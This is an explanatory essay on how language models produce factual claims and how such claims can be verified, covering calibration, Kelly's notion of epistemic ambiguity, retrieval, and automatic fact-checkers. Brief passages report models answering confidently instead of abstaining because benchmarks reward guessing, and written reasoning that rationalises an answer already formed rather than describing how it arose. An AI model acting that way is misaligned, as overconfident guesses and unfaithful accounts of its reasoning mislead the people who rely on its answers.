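# Verifying AI outputs by their sources, training data, subject coverage and query wording

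## How language models produce claims, and how claims are usually checked

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly calculating which fragment of text is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and people ask them factual questions, such as when a law took effect or which drugs interact. The answers often resemble the work of a careful human writer, with dates and references where a reader would expect them. Verifying an AI output means finding out whether a person should believe it, and on what grounds. When readers check each other's claims, they usually assume that the writer found something out and then wrote it down, but a language model produces its sentences by predicting text.

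In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three popular chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. None of them searched the web. ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, gave a title and placed the work at Carnegie Mellon University in 2002. DeepSeek's chatbot gave a different title, at Harvard in 2005, and Meta's Llama gave a third, at MIT in 2007. All three titles and years were wrong, as the dissertation dates from 2001. Newer models may well do better on this question, but they still generate sentences in the same way.

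### From tokens to a dated sentence

A language model processes text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The word DEEPSEEK, for instance, can reach a model as D, EEP, SEE and K. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds the word contains, and it answered 2 or 3 each time. Tokens partly explain the error, because the model does not receive the letters one by one. A related model, DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate steps before its answer, spelled the word letter by letter and got the count right.

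For any stretch of tokens, the model computes how probable each entry in the vocabulary is as the next one. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, write this as

P(token_i | token_1, token_2, …, token_{i−1})

and give the example of "To be or not to", after which a model might put the highest probability on "be". To get a whole answer, software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

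Suppose a model is continuing the text "Adam Kalai completed his dissertation in", and it computes a probability of 0.30 for 2002, 0.25 for 2001, 0.20 for 2003 and 0.25 for everything else. (The numbers are invented, and each year counts as one token for simplicity.) If the software always takes the most probable token, it prints 2002. If it draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, it prints 2002 in about three runs out of ten and the correct year, 2001, in about one out of four. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026), a survey of research on false outputs, lists this selection step among the influences on what a model gets wrong. Either way, the chosen year becomes part of the text that the model continues. If that year is 2002, the reader sees only "2002", and the sentence would look the same if its probability had been 0.99 instead of 0.30.

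A language model can produce a citation in the same way. After a statement about sleep and memory and an opening bracket, the surnames of sleep researchers become probable. Once "Smith" is in the text, some years become more likely than others, and the model outputs "(Smith, 2019)". Matthew Kelly uses nearly the same example in the 2026 preprint *Statistical Structure and the Failure of Pointing*. Kelly describes the string as a likely continuation of the surrounding text, whereas a scholar's citation points to a particular work. The string may still match a real paper, and even the right one.

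### Where the probabilities come from

A language model is an artificial neural network, a very long calculation whose result depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Unusually, the developers released the training text along with the models.

Pretraining largely determines the final values of the model's parameters. Developers collect a very large body of text, the corpus, and run the model over it. At each position, the training program compares the model's probabilities with the token that comes next in the text. The penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, so it is about 1.2 for a probability of 0.30 and about 0.1 for a probability of 0.90. After each batch of text, typically millions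 of tokens, an algorithm adjusts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss. No step in this process tests whether a passage is true or records which document a given change in the parameters came from.

Olmo 3 was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of text, which *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts at 23.7 terabytes. At two bytes per parameter, the smaller Olmo 3 model takes up about 14 gigabytes. The text is about 1,700 times larger, so the model cannot store most of it word for word. Models do memorise some sequences verbatim, as Millière and Buckner note, but this capacity is limited, and models also produce text that is not in the corpus.

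The parameters stay fixed once training ends, but the activations vary from one question to the next. Activations are the intermediate numbers that the network computes between the input and the output probabilities. The network turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers, and revises that vector layer by layer using information from other tokens. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", the vector for "it" picks up information from the vector for "class". A list of a thousand numbers is also a point in a space of a thousand dimensions, so researchers talk about regions and directions in a model's representational space. Some directions correspond to things people have words for. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Kelly, 2026), a companion preprint, reviews experiments that found directions for geographical location, for time, and for the truth or falsehood of a statement.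 When researchers shifted the activations along such a direction, the model's output changed accordingly.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training turns it into a model people can use. Developers first fine-tune it on example prompts with good responses. They often then use preference training, which raises the probability of the better response in each pair, and reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's answers and training makes the high-scoring kind more probable. Olmo 3's post-training used about 45 billion tokens, less than one per cent of the number used in pretraining. The Olmo developers release copies of their models from successive stages, and *Represented but misread* (2026) uses such copies to trace what post-training changes at each step.

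Post-training could teach a model to write "I don't know" when its probabilities are spread over many possible answers, as in the dissertation example, but the usual tests discourage this. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten well-known benchmarks score answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. On such a test, an answer with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero, so developers who tune a model for the score end up with one that names a year even when it is unsure. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) have since made this argument in *Nature*, in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

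### Answering from documents

A model can also answer using documents supplied with the question. The standard arrangement is retrieval-augmented generation. Letitia Parcalabescu, on the research blog of the AI company Aleph Alpha, describes it as a retriever that picks documents out of an archive and a language model that uses them to write an answer. Distant Reader's *A Few Thoughts on AI*, a library blog post, describes how software indexes the documents by converting them to vectors, converts the question to a vector as well, finds the documents that match, and gives them to the model as input. This input, which engineers call the context, contains both the question and the retrieved passages, and the model computes its next tokens from all of it.

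Suppose the retriever had found a library record of Kalai's dissertation. The context would then include the year 2001, and the probability of that year might rise from 0.25 to nearly 1. The reader could also open the same record. When the model answers from its parameters alone, the reader has no such record to open, because the model contains no file on Kalai, only billions of numbers that jointly make some continuations more probable than others.

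A model with retrieval still writes by predicting the next token, and it can cite a fetched source for a sentence that the source does not support. Kelly treats the retriever as a separate mechanism because it supplies any link in the finished answer that a reader can follow to a source.

### How readers check a claim made by a person

If a historian of computing, rather than a chatbot, writes that Kalai finished his dissertation in 2002 and adds a footnote, a reader can check whether the cited work gives that year. If there is no footnote, the reader can ask how the historian knows. "I have the title page here" is a stronger reason to trust the date than "I worked it out from his first job," and the reader can judge this before anyone checks the year itself. A historian who has spent years studying the period is also more likely to get such details right, and one who publishes under a real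 name has to print a correction for any error or lose some standing.

This works because of how the claim was produced. In Kelly's description, a scholar who cites properly has read the source, judged what it supports and cited it on that basis, so someone else can retrace those steps. Courts and journals formalise this process. People rely on court transcripts partly because they tend to be correct, but Kelly emphasises the sworn testimony, cross-examination and rules of evidence behind them. Likewise, a peer-reviewed finding earns trust through the experiment behind it and the scrutiny it went through.

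This picture is a little idealised, since scholars do cite papers they have not read, and reviewers miss things. Still, when a person cites a paper without reading it, others can ask them what they actually read, and there is a true answer.

These checks are less reliable when a chatbot answers from its parameters. A reference it gives may not lead to a real source. If the reader asks "how do you know?", the model generates its reply token by token, just as it generated the first answer, and the reply may not describe how that answer arose. Kelly cites interpretability research (the study of what goes on inside these networks) in which a model's activations represented the correct answer before the model had written the reasoning that supposedly led to it. A company may be accountable for the product as a whole, but no author is accountable for the particular sentence.

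### Calibration

People also judge a claim by how sure the speaker sounds. This is reasonable if the speaker is usually right when sure and less often right when hesitant. For a model, the corresponding property is calibration, which is how closely its confidence, stated or computed, matches how often its answers are correct.

If a model assigns a confidence of 0.9 to 50 answers and gets 45 right, and assigns 0.6 to another 50 and gets 30 right, it is perfectly calibrated even though 25 of its 100 answers are wrong. A second model that also gets 75 right but assigns 0.95 to every answer is just as accurate, but overconfident by 20 percentage points. A third model that gets 75 right and assigns 0.75 to every answer would also be calibrated, but its confidence figures would not help a reader decide which answers to look up.

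Kalai and colleagues illustrate calibration with a weather forecaster, an example they take from the statistician Dawid: it should rain on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast of rain. They also explain why pretraining pushes models toward calibration. Suppose that 2001 follows a certain phrase in 70% of the places where the phrase occurs, and that one other year follows it in the rest. A model that gives 2001 a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of about 0.61 there. If it gives 0.9 instead, the loss rises to about 0.76, because the model is penalized much more when the other year appears. Pretraining therefore tends to remove overconfidence, but later training on a different objective can bring it back. OpenAI's plots for GPT-4, a 2023 model, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show good calibration on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and worse calibration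 after it.

A token probability applies to a specific string of text, and most facts can be worded in many ways, so the 0.30 on "2002" is not necessarily the model's confidence that Kalai finished in 2002. If a chatbot writes "I am 90% sure", that phrase is also generated text, and its reliability depends on how often the answers that include it are correct.

### Kelly's proposal

In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Kelly calls the outputs of language models epistemically ambiguous, meaning that they have the form of knowledge claims, but the process that produced them did not follow the evidence such claims normally rest on. Kelly proposes that people who verify these outputs consider not only accuracy but also the distribution of the training corpus, how well the model's representations cover the subject, and the features of the query that determine which regions of the representational space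 the model uses. Kelly deposited the preprint in the PhilSci Archive, a repository for philosophy of science, in May 2026. It makes this proposal in one sentence and leaves the method to later work.

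## What makes an AI output epistemically ambiguous

A true sentence can be epistemically ambiguous in Kelly's sense. Suppose a chatbot without web search answers a question about Adam Kalai with "He completed his dissertation in 2001." The year is right, but the model generated it from next-token probabilities, without looking up the dissertation or a record of it. The term doesn't cover a limerick from the same chatbot, because readers don't take a limerick as a report of what someone found out.

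*Beyond Pattern Matching* bases the term "epistemically ambiguous" on an account of what kind of system a language model is. Kelly argues that the usual description, a pattern-matching engine, fits the task a model is trained on but leaves out the system that training produces, which Kelly calls one of representational compression. This system encodes the distinctions and relations in human writing, and its outputs are reconstructions from that encoding. A reconstruction can be accurate, and it can be laid out like a careful argument because the corpus contains careful arguments. But a claim ordinarily gets its authority from the evidence, reasoning, experience or testimony behind it, and a reader cannot find that history by inspecting the words. Kelly therefore calls the ambiguity structural, meaning that it is more than uncertainty about whether the output is accurate.

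Kelly also offers "epistemically ambiguous" as a term readers can apply to an output without taking a side in a dispute over whether language models know anything. Yildirim and Paul proposed in 2024 that the models acquire something like worldly knowledge, and Goddu, Noë and Thompson replied that skill at prediction does not establish causal understanding.

### A scholar's sentence and a model's

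A sleep researcher might read a paper and accurately write, "Smith (2019) found that a short nap improved recall of word lists." A language model without retrieval could generate the same sentence. Both sentences would be true, and anyone who looked up the paper would find support for both.

The difference shows when a reader asks follow-up questions. The researcher can say how many people took part and whether she had doubts about the control group, because she read the paper. The model will also generate answers, and some may be right, but the reader has no reason to treat them as reports of reading. The researcher would also have written something else if Smith had found no effect. The model's sentence could have changed only if the training text had changed, and enough enthusiastic writing about naps elsewhere might have kept it the same.

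The researcher's sentence is grounded, meaning that the process behind it followed the evidence. Kelly uses the term "grounding recoverability" for how far an independent checker can trace an output back to the evidence it came from. A grounded sentence can be hard to trace. If the researcher leaves out the citation, a stranger cannot tell that she read the paper. For the model's sentence, the stranger can find Smith's paper and confirm that it supports the claim, but cannot tell whether the sentence came from Smith's abstract, from forty other papers that mention Smith, or from general habits of writing about sleep. Kelly wants evaluations of language models to target grounding recoverability, but gives no scale for it and acknowledges not having measured it in deployed systems.

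If a student copies the citation from someone else's bibliography, this third copy of the sentence is, by the definition, as ambiguous as the model's. People can therefore produce ambiguous citations too. The student is at fault for not opening the source, but a model without retrieval has no source to open when it produces the citation.

### Falsehood, doubt, hallucination and bullshit

Epistemic ambiguity is easy to confuse with error. The two vary independently, as the dissertation example shows:

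| | The sentence gives 2001 (true) | The sentence gives 2002 (false) |
|---|---|---|
| The process followed the evidence | A historian copies the year from the title page | A historian misreads a smudged title page |
| The process did not follow the evidence | A chatbot generates 2001 from its parameters | A chatbot generates 2002 from its parameters |

Ambiguity in Kelly's sense is also different from doubt. If a well-calibrated model gave 2001 a probability of 0.99, the answer would be nearly certain but still ambiguous. The historian with the smudged page may be quite unsure of the year, but her guess is grounded in the page.

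An ambiguous question creates a different problem, which Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, state formally. People in different situations can type the same prompt. For each situation h, let P_human(h) be the set of propositions that a suitably well-informed person could draw from reliable content. An answer is safe whatever the person meant only if it lies in the intersection of these sets:

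⋂ P_human(h), taken over every situation h that could lead to that prompt

Suppose two people ask for the population of Cambridge, one meaning the English city and the other the city in Massachusetts. "About 146,000" answers the first person's question but misleads the second. An answer that names both cities and gives a figure for each would mislead neither. A clearer question would remove this kind of ambiguity but not Kelly's kind, because a model without retrieval would still produce the figure for the English city without consulting a census.

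Researchers use "hallucination" in several senses, and the overlap with Kelly's term depends on which one they have in mind. *Language Without Propositions* (2026), an article in the journal *Philosophies*, reserves the word for false or fabricated information, so the correct answer "2001" is not a hallucination. Floridi and colleagues define it as a failure of support. If P_AI(h) is the set of propositions that a person would take from the model's output, the system hallucinates when

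P_AI(h) ⊈ P_human(h)

that is, when the output contains something that the well-informed person could not have drawn from reliable content. A hallucination in this sense is unwarranted, and it may be true by accident. This comes closer to Kelly, but it compares the output with what the evidence supports, while Kelly asks how the system got there. "2001" passes the test, since a library record supports it, and remains epistemically ambiguous. *Chinese Chat Room*, a philosophical paper on AI hallucination, describes a wider usage from work on systems that answer from a supplied text. There an output can count as a hallucination if the supplied text cannot confirm it, even if it is correct. Given a text about Leonardo's paintings, "Leonardo liked long walks" would qualify.

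The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" for speech by someone who does not care whether it is true, unlike a liar, who wants to hide the truth. *Language Without Propositions* compares hallucination to bullshit because training rewards a plausible continuation whether or not it matches the facts. But the article argues that a bullshitter understands the difference between true and false and ignores it, whereas a language model has no representation of truth to ignore. That last claim is open to doubt. In experiments Kelly reviews, a probe, which is a simple classifier trained to read truth or falsehood off a model's activations, worked in subject areas that were not in its training data. Kelly's own term applies either way, because it concerns how a sentence was produced rather than the speaker's attitude, which was Frankfurt's concern. Even if a model's activations did mark a sentence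 as true, the sentence would still have been produced without examining the evidence for it.

### Kelly's argument

Kelly's *Statistical Structure and the Failure of Pointing* argues for treating this as a permanent feature of language models.

1. Training compresses the corpus. It keeps what recurs across many texts and does not keep what does not recur.
2. The way people cite recurs. The link from one particular citation to what that source shows does not.
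3. So training preserves the form of citing and loses its function, which is to point to a source.
4. An output is grounded only if the process that produced it followed the evidence for it.
5. A larger model does more compression of the same kind. Scale alone can therefore make outputs more accurate and better calibrated, but it cannot make them grounded.

Kelly calls the conclusion the Grounding Ceiling. It is meant to follow from the nature of compression, not from the mistakes of current models, so a model that never gave a false citation would not refute it.

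The archive dates *Statistical Structure* to 26 April 2026 and lists its companion paper, *Beyond Pattern Matching*, as submitted to a special issue of the journal *Synthese*, not as accepted. A brief search found no published reply to either preprint and no later work by Kelly that supplies the missing method.

Kelly bases the claim about compression on a mathematical result from Delétang and colleagues. If a model gives the next token a probability p, a coding program can store that token in about −log₂ p bits, or 1.7 bits for a probability of 0.30 and 0.15 bits for 0.90. Better prediction therefore makes the file smaller. This compression is lossless, so anyone who has the model and the stored bits can restore the whole text, including a citation that occurs only once. A chatbot has only the model. This partly supports Kelly, because the bits supply what the model failed to predict, and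 unrepeated details are hard to predict. But it does not prove that all unrepeated details are lost from the parameters, and models do memorise some passages word for word. The claim looks sound as a tendency, but Kelly needs it to hold in every case. Kelly also distinguishes representational compression from the result of Delétang and colleagues in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, so the result supports the claim less than the other preprint suggests.

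The claim about citations is conceptual. Philosophers call words such as "here" and "now" indexicals because what they refer to depends on the occasion of use. Kelly extends the term to citations, dated observations and other expressions that tie a claim to one particular piece of evidence. A model trained on many papers that cite Smith (2019) learns which claims the citation tends to follow and in which fields, and that citations generally name sources and support claims. In Kelly's view, this does not give the model the link between a claim and its evidence, which exists only where a writer went to the source and cited it on that basis. Kelly compares the model to a JPEG, which also discards information about where the picture came from but does not generate text that looks like a statement of its origin.

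Kelly draws on the epistemology of testimony, particularly Elizabeth Fricker's work, for the requirement that a grounded output come from a process that followed the evidence. On this view, a hearer's belief must be true and must also stand in the right relation to a speaker who knows. Some philosophers reject this commitment.

The last step assumes that greater capability never changes the kind of process involved. The letter-counting test with DeepSeek-R1 may be a counterexample. The model spelled out DEEPSEEK and then counted the Ds. The evidence for its answer was the word in the prompt, and it appears to have gone through that word letter by letter, without a retriever. Kelly could reply that written steps sometimes rationalise an answer already present in the activations, but showing that this sometimes happens isn't enough to establish a ceiling. The argument is stronger for claims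 whose evidence lies outside the prompt, such as what a paper found or when a law took effect.

Kelly adds a Control Ceiling, the claim that developers cannot assume post-training, such as fine-tuning and preference training, will rewrite whatever stable patterns of behaviour a model acquired in pretraining. Unlike the Grounding Ceiling, this claim is conditional on an unconfirmed account of how a model's internal states move during generation.

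### Citations that do recur

If thousands of documents give the same summary of a famous paper, a model can store that summary the way it stores the fact that Paris is the capital of France, a particular fact that training preserves well. Kelly anticipates this objection and answers that repetition teaches a model only how a citation is used in text. But that use includes which words follow "Smith (2019) found that", and those words may accurately report the finding.

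Kelly conflates what Smith found with the event of a writer relying on Smith. The finding can recur and a model can store it, but the parameters cannot contain the event, because it is part of how a particular sentence came about. The objection therefore refutes the claim that a model cannot store what a source shows, but not the claim that a model without retrieval does not consult the source when it writes. Kelly's argument would be better without the premise about recurrence.

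The text about a source that recurs in training data is mostly written by other people. *Language Without Propositions* cites an analysis of large corpora from before 2020, which contained far more sentences calling Pluto the ninth planet than calling it a dwarf planet. If a hundred papers overstate Smith's result and Smith's own paper states it correctly once, a model may well reproduce the overstatement.

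The objection is harder to answer if the corpus contained Smith's paper and the model memorised it. A scholar who cites the paper from memory ten years after reading it also relies on a trace the text left, so an objector can ask why her sentence should be grounded if the model's is not. The disagreement is about whether adjusting parameters to fit a text counts as reading it for evidence. Kelly's best answer is that the scholar judged what the paper supports, whereas pretraining lowers the loss on Smith's tokens in the same way as on an advertisement's. That seems right about pretraining, but less obviously right about later training in which a grader rewards a model for weighing evidence correctly.

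### Reliable processes and instruments

Reliabilism, a theory associated with the philosopher Alvin Goldman, holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that produces a high proportion of true beliefs. *Chinese Chat Room* considers applying this theory to language models. Goldman's formula concerns psychological processes, and a model may have no beliefs, but its readers do. If a reader believes a chatbot's answers to a certain kind of question, and 98% of those answers are true, a reliabilist can call the reader's beliefs justified even though every answer is epistemically ambiguous.

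Kelly's court transcript example does not refute reliabilism. A reliabilist can reply that the oath and cross-examination matter because they make transcripts reliable. Kelly has shown that accuracy and grounding are different properties, but a reliabilist can accept that.

The reliabilist's difficulty is finding out whether the process is reliable. *Hallucination, reliability, and the role of generative AI in science* (Rathkopf, 2025) discusses this for scientific models such as AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of molecules. Nobody fully understands how such a model works inside, so researchers rely on its track record. Another philosopher, Duede, calls this approach "brute inductivism", and its weakness is that past success may not carry over to new kinds of cases. Rathkopf does not reject these models, and argues that scientists can neutralise the dangerous errors, which are both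 seriously misleading and hard to anticipate, by building theory into the training and screening the outputs for likely errors. A chatbot that answers questions on subjects as different as naps and case law has little comparable theory to constrain it. Its users depend more on test results for similar questions, and so on how they decide which questions are similar.

People also trust thermometers, which don't follow evidence as a scholar does, but a thermometer is in contact with what it measures. If the water were hotter, the reading would be higher, and anyone can test the instrument in melting ice. A language model has no such contact with most of what its outputs describe. If a legislature amends a law after training ends, the model's parameters don't change. In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, Cojocariu (2026) makes a related point about meaning, contrasting the model's causal relation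 to the world, described as inherited ancestry, with direct coupling. Readers also interpret the two kinds of output differently. "Smith (2019) found" suggests that someone read a paper, whereas nobody who sees "21 °C" on a display supposes that the thermometer read one.

The comparison helps the reliabilist in one respect, by showing that reliance without grounding can be perfectly sensible. It also shows how much the everyday case depends on testing and physical understanding.

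### When someone checks the answer

The chemist August Kekulé said he got the idea of the benzene ring from a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. Chemists accept the ring because of later evidence, and the daydream does not count against it. Similarly, if a reader opens Smith's paper and confirms the model's sentence, she seems to have no reason to care where the sentence came from.

Once a reader has checked a sentence against the cited paper, it no longer matters that a model wrote it, because her belief rests on the paper and the model only supplied a suggestion. But people often use chatbots to avoid this checking, and most of the difficulty lies with outputs that no one has fully checked. Someone who checks five of the forty claims in a summary needs a reason to believe the other thirty-five, and that reason depends partly on who or what wrote the summary. If a scholar wrote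 it, five accurate citations are evidence that she reads what she cites, so her other citations are more likely to be accurate. Five accurate citations of famous papers from a model are weaker evidence that it will cite an obscure paper accurately.

### Whether retrieval restores grounding

Kelly calls a system with a retriever a hybrid and attributes any grounding in its answers to the retriever. Retrieval seems to supply the link that Kelly finds missing, but the ceiling still applies to the part that generates text.

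This reply keeps the ceiling but applies it to only one component, and users deal with the whole system, which need not share that limit. The retriever finds a library record, but the language model writes the sentence, and the record affects the sentence only by changing next-token probabilities. If that counts as following the evidence, then the model can itself follow evidence to some extent once it has a document, and Kelly's division of labour fails. If it does not count, then an answer with retrieval is no more grounded than one without, even though the reader now has a document to open.

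On the second reading, retrieval improves grounding recoverability without producing grounding. The first reading seems more natural when the answer depends on the document. Suppose someone altered the library record to read 1998. If the system's answer also changed to 1998, the answer would have depended on the record. If it stayed at 2001, the cited record would have played no part in producing it, and the sentence would be as ambiguous as before. Retrieval can therefore restore grounding in particular answers, but the presence of a retrieved source does not show that it has.

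### Reference is a different question

"Grounding" has other meanings, and one of them is the subject of a lively debate that could seem to settle Kelly's question. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) distinguish five:

- Referential grounding connects a representation to a thing in the world, as "Paris" refers to Paris.
- Sensorimotor grounding connects a concept to perception and movement, as "football" to the feel of kicking.
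- Relational grounding connects words to other words, as "bachelor" to "unmarried".
- Communicative grounding is the work two speakers do to make sure they understand each other.
- Epistemic grounding connects language to stored information. The medical program MYCIN, for example, consulted a knowledge base of facts and rules about blood infections.

Philosophers dispute how a system that computes with vectors learned from text could have states that refer to anything in the world. Some argue that certain language models, particularly those fine-tuned on human feedback, have the causal and historical relations to the world that reference requires. Cojocariu objects that such models borrow their connection to the world from the human raters. Floridi and colleagues hold that language models get around the problem by using content that people have already connected to the world. *Beyond Hooking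 Onto the World* (2026) suggests that reference, if it arises at all, does so because human practice leaves relational traces in language, which training turns into stable numerical relations.

As Kelly points out, settling this debate would not answer Kelly's question. Someone who guesses the year Paris got its first bridge refers to Paris but has no evidence for the year. Likewise, "Smith (2019)" in a model's output could refer to the real paper even though the model did not consult it. Conversely, a clerk who carefully copies a register entry written in a script she cannot read follows her source without understanding what the entry is about.

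Kelly places the question under epistemic grounding, but the term only loosely matches it. Coelho Mollo and Millière use the term for any link to stored information, and they allow that a model's own weights might work as a knowledge base. A model that has stored Kalai's graduation year could therefore be epistemically grounded in their sense when it outputs "2001", but not in Kelly's, because storing a fact is different from following the evidence for it.

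### What checking can change

Kelly proposes that verification should examine the training corpus, the model's coverage of the subject and the structure of the query, as well as accuracy. None of these checks can remove epistemic ambiguity, because it depends on how the output was produced, which later checks can't change. If a reader finds the year 2001 in the library record and writes it down, her sentence is grounded, but the chatbot's remains ambiguous even if the two match word for word.

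The checks can still give the reader a reason to rely on an output. If the corpus mentions Kalai's dissertation often and correctly, the model does well on questions about computer scientists, and rewording the question does not change the answer, then "2001" is probably right. This is the kind of evidence a reliabilist asks for, which is odd in a proposal from an author who insists that reliability and grounding are different. Grounding recoverability, which *Statistical Structure* makes the main target for evaluation, does not appear in the sentence that proposes the checks. Anyone who wants to know where an output came from also needs to trace its source, since an output could pass the corpus, coverage and query checks even if nobody can identify that source.

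## Checking whether the output is true

Researchers know how to measure accuracy better than anything else Kelly wants people to examine. Surface accuracy is whether the statements in an output are true, however the model produced them. Checking it requires the text and some evidence about the world, but not access to the model or its training corpus.

### Scoring an answer claim by claim

A long answer often mixes true statements with false ones, so researchers score each claim separately. Suppose a chatbot writes, "Albert Einstein was born in Ulm in 1879. He received the 1922 Nobel Prize in Physics for his theory of relativity, and he moved to the United States in 1933." A person or program splits this into claims that could be true or false independently, looks for evidence on each one, and judges whether the evidence supports it.

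| Claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Einstein was born in Ulm | Biographies agree | Supported |
| Einstein was born in 1879 | Biographies agree | Supported |
| Einstein received the 1922 physics prize | He received the 1921 prize, a year late; Niels Bohr received the 1922 prize | Not supported |
| Einstein received the prize for relativity | The prize citation names the photoelectric effect | Not supported |
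| Einstein moved to the United States in 1933 | Biographies agree | Supported |

The score is the number of supported claims divided by the number of all claims, here 3/5 or 0.6.

Every step affects that score. If the checker had treated Einstein's place and year of birth as one claim, the same answer would score 2/4, or 0.5. The year of the prize is tricky to judge. *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng et al., 2026) uses nearly the same example and points out that a search will return pages that mention both 1921 and 1922. If the checker misread them and accepted the claim, the score would rise to 0.8. A claim can also lack support just because the search found nothing, so a score of 0.6 doesn't always mean that two claims in five are false.

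*ElementCheck* (2026) credits FActScore, which Min and colleagues published in 2023, as the first method to check long texts by splitting them into their smallest claims. FActScore compares each claim with a knowledge source that its users consider reliable. According to *Stick to What You Know* (2026), it was designed for biographies, and on more general questions it often produces claims that no outside source could verify. In 2024 Wei and colleagues introduced SAFE, which searches the web instead. Checking one claim with SAFE can take five web searches and eight model calls: one to reword the claim so that it stands alone, one to test its relevance, five to write search queries, and one to give the verdict.

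### How often automatic checkers are wrong

A checker's most harmful mistake is to pass an unsupported claim as supported. Zheng and colleagues measured how often this happens on two test sets, one with human labels. Their system, EAVer, groups claims about the same person or thing, searches only when the model's confidence is low, and saves short notes on the evidence to use when checking later claims.

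| System | Searches per answer | Unsupported claims passed (VeriFastScore test set) | Unsupported claims passed (FaStFact-Bench, human labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore (2023) | 36 | 57% | 47% |
| SAFE (2024) | 107 | 64% | 66% |
| VeriFastScore (2025) | 16 | 38% | 36% |
| EAVer (2026) | 3 | 42% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no search | 0 | 69% | 42% |

The best of these systems still accept more than a third of the claims they should reject. The developers of one of the systems made this comparison. EAVer runs on a model with only 8 billion parameters, so it might do better with a stronger one. Its confidence ratings were also a poor guide to its accuracy. Its verdicts were right for 85% of the claims it marked as high confidence, 67% of those marked medium and 80% of those marked low.

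Better searching would not fix all of this. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, used a 9-billion-parameter model to check 293 claims against small collections that contained the right evidence. The system answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that the evidence settled, and in 33 of them the model had the complete evidence in its input. The model declined to decide in 15 of those 33 cases, and in the other 18 it reached a verdict that the program's safety rules overturned.

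One claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The model received a sentence that contradicts this and reasoned correctly that the claim was false, but then entered "supported" as its verdict. Because that verdict had no supporting passage, a rule in the program changed it to "not enough information".

When Pavlíček and colleagues replaced the small collections with full ones, including about 21 million passages from Wikipedia, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 percentage points. More elaborate search procedures didn't recover the loss. The model is small, and the researchers had used the same claims while developing the system, so the exact figures may not carry over. The result still shows that a checker can give the wrong verdict even when it has the right page.

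The labels in the test sets are also uncertain. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) screened 1,749 examples from fact-checking benchmarks and flagged 344 as possibly ambiguous or mislabelled, so that people could inspect them. Some of a checker's apparent errors may therefore be errors in the labels.

### Names, dates and serial numbers

Some details can be checked against a record without judgement. Sigloch and Benzmüller (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains*, built such a check into HAIMEDA, a system that drafts damage reports on medical devices for an expert witness in Germany. A program extracts dates, numbers and identifiers from the expert's input and from the draft, and compares them. It treats 2024-11-03 and 03.11.2024 as the same date, but it would flag a serial number with two digits swapped. For ordinary sentences, it computes how similar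 the draft is to the source text.

Sigloch and Benzmüller deliberately put errors into reports and ran 100 tests of each component. The exact comparison found 83% of the false values, and the similarity scores found 72% of the false statements. The program can only compare values that its patterns recognise. It also checks the draft against the expert's input, not against the device, so a serial number that the expert copied wrongly would pass.

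The evidence that HAIMEDA helps in practice comes from one expert, who wrote three reports with the system and three without it. He worked about 30% faster with it, although his final review took twice as long. Six reports by one person are too few to predict how other experts would do, and Sigloch and Benzmüller did not test whether experts come to accept the drafts too readily.

### Checks that use only the model

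A checker with no evidence to consult can still look for signs of uncertainty in the model's output. The simplest is the probability of the answer, the product of the probabilities of its tokens. An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has a probability of 0.36. Software usually adds the natural logarithms instead, which gives −1.02 here. Both scores penalise long answers, and both measure the probability of one wording rather than of the fact it states.

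Another approach is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues proposed in 2023, does this by meaning. The software groups answers that mean the same thing and computes

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. Suppose a model answers the question about Kalai's dissertation ten times. Seven answers give 2001 in various wordings, two give 2002 and one gives 2003, so the entropy is 0.80. It would be 0 if all ten answers gave the same year, and 1.61 if five different years came up twice each.

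Agreement among a model's answers doesn't prove that they are true. If DeepSeek-V3 had counted two Ds in DEEPSEEK on every attempt, the entropy of its answers would have been zero, but they would still have been wrong.

### Questions with several right answers

Answers can also vary because more than one is right. Asked for a medication for type 2 diabetes, a model might say metformin on one run and a sulfonylurea on the next, and both are correct. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, studied what this does to methods that estimate uncertainty. They write p for the model's distribution over answers and p* for a reference distribution over the valid ones, and split the total uncertainty into two parts:

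CE(p*, p) = H(p*) + KL(p*‖p)

CE is the cross-entropy between the two distributions. H(p*) is the spread among the valid answers, which training cannot remove. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model is from the reference, and an uncertainty method should detect this part.

If a question has only one right answer, H(p*) is zero and the divergence equals −ln of the probability the model gives that answer. High entropy then guarantees a large divergence, because a model that spreads its probability widely can't put much of it on the right answer. Low entropy usually means a small divergence if the model is accurate on average.

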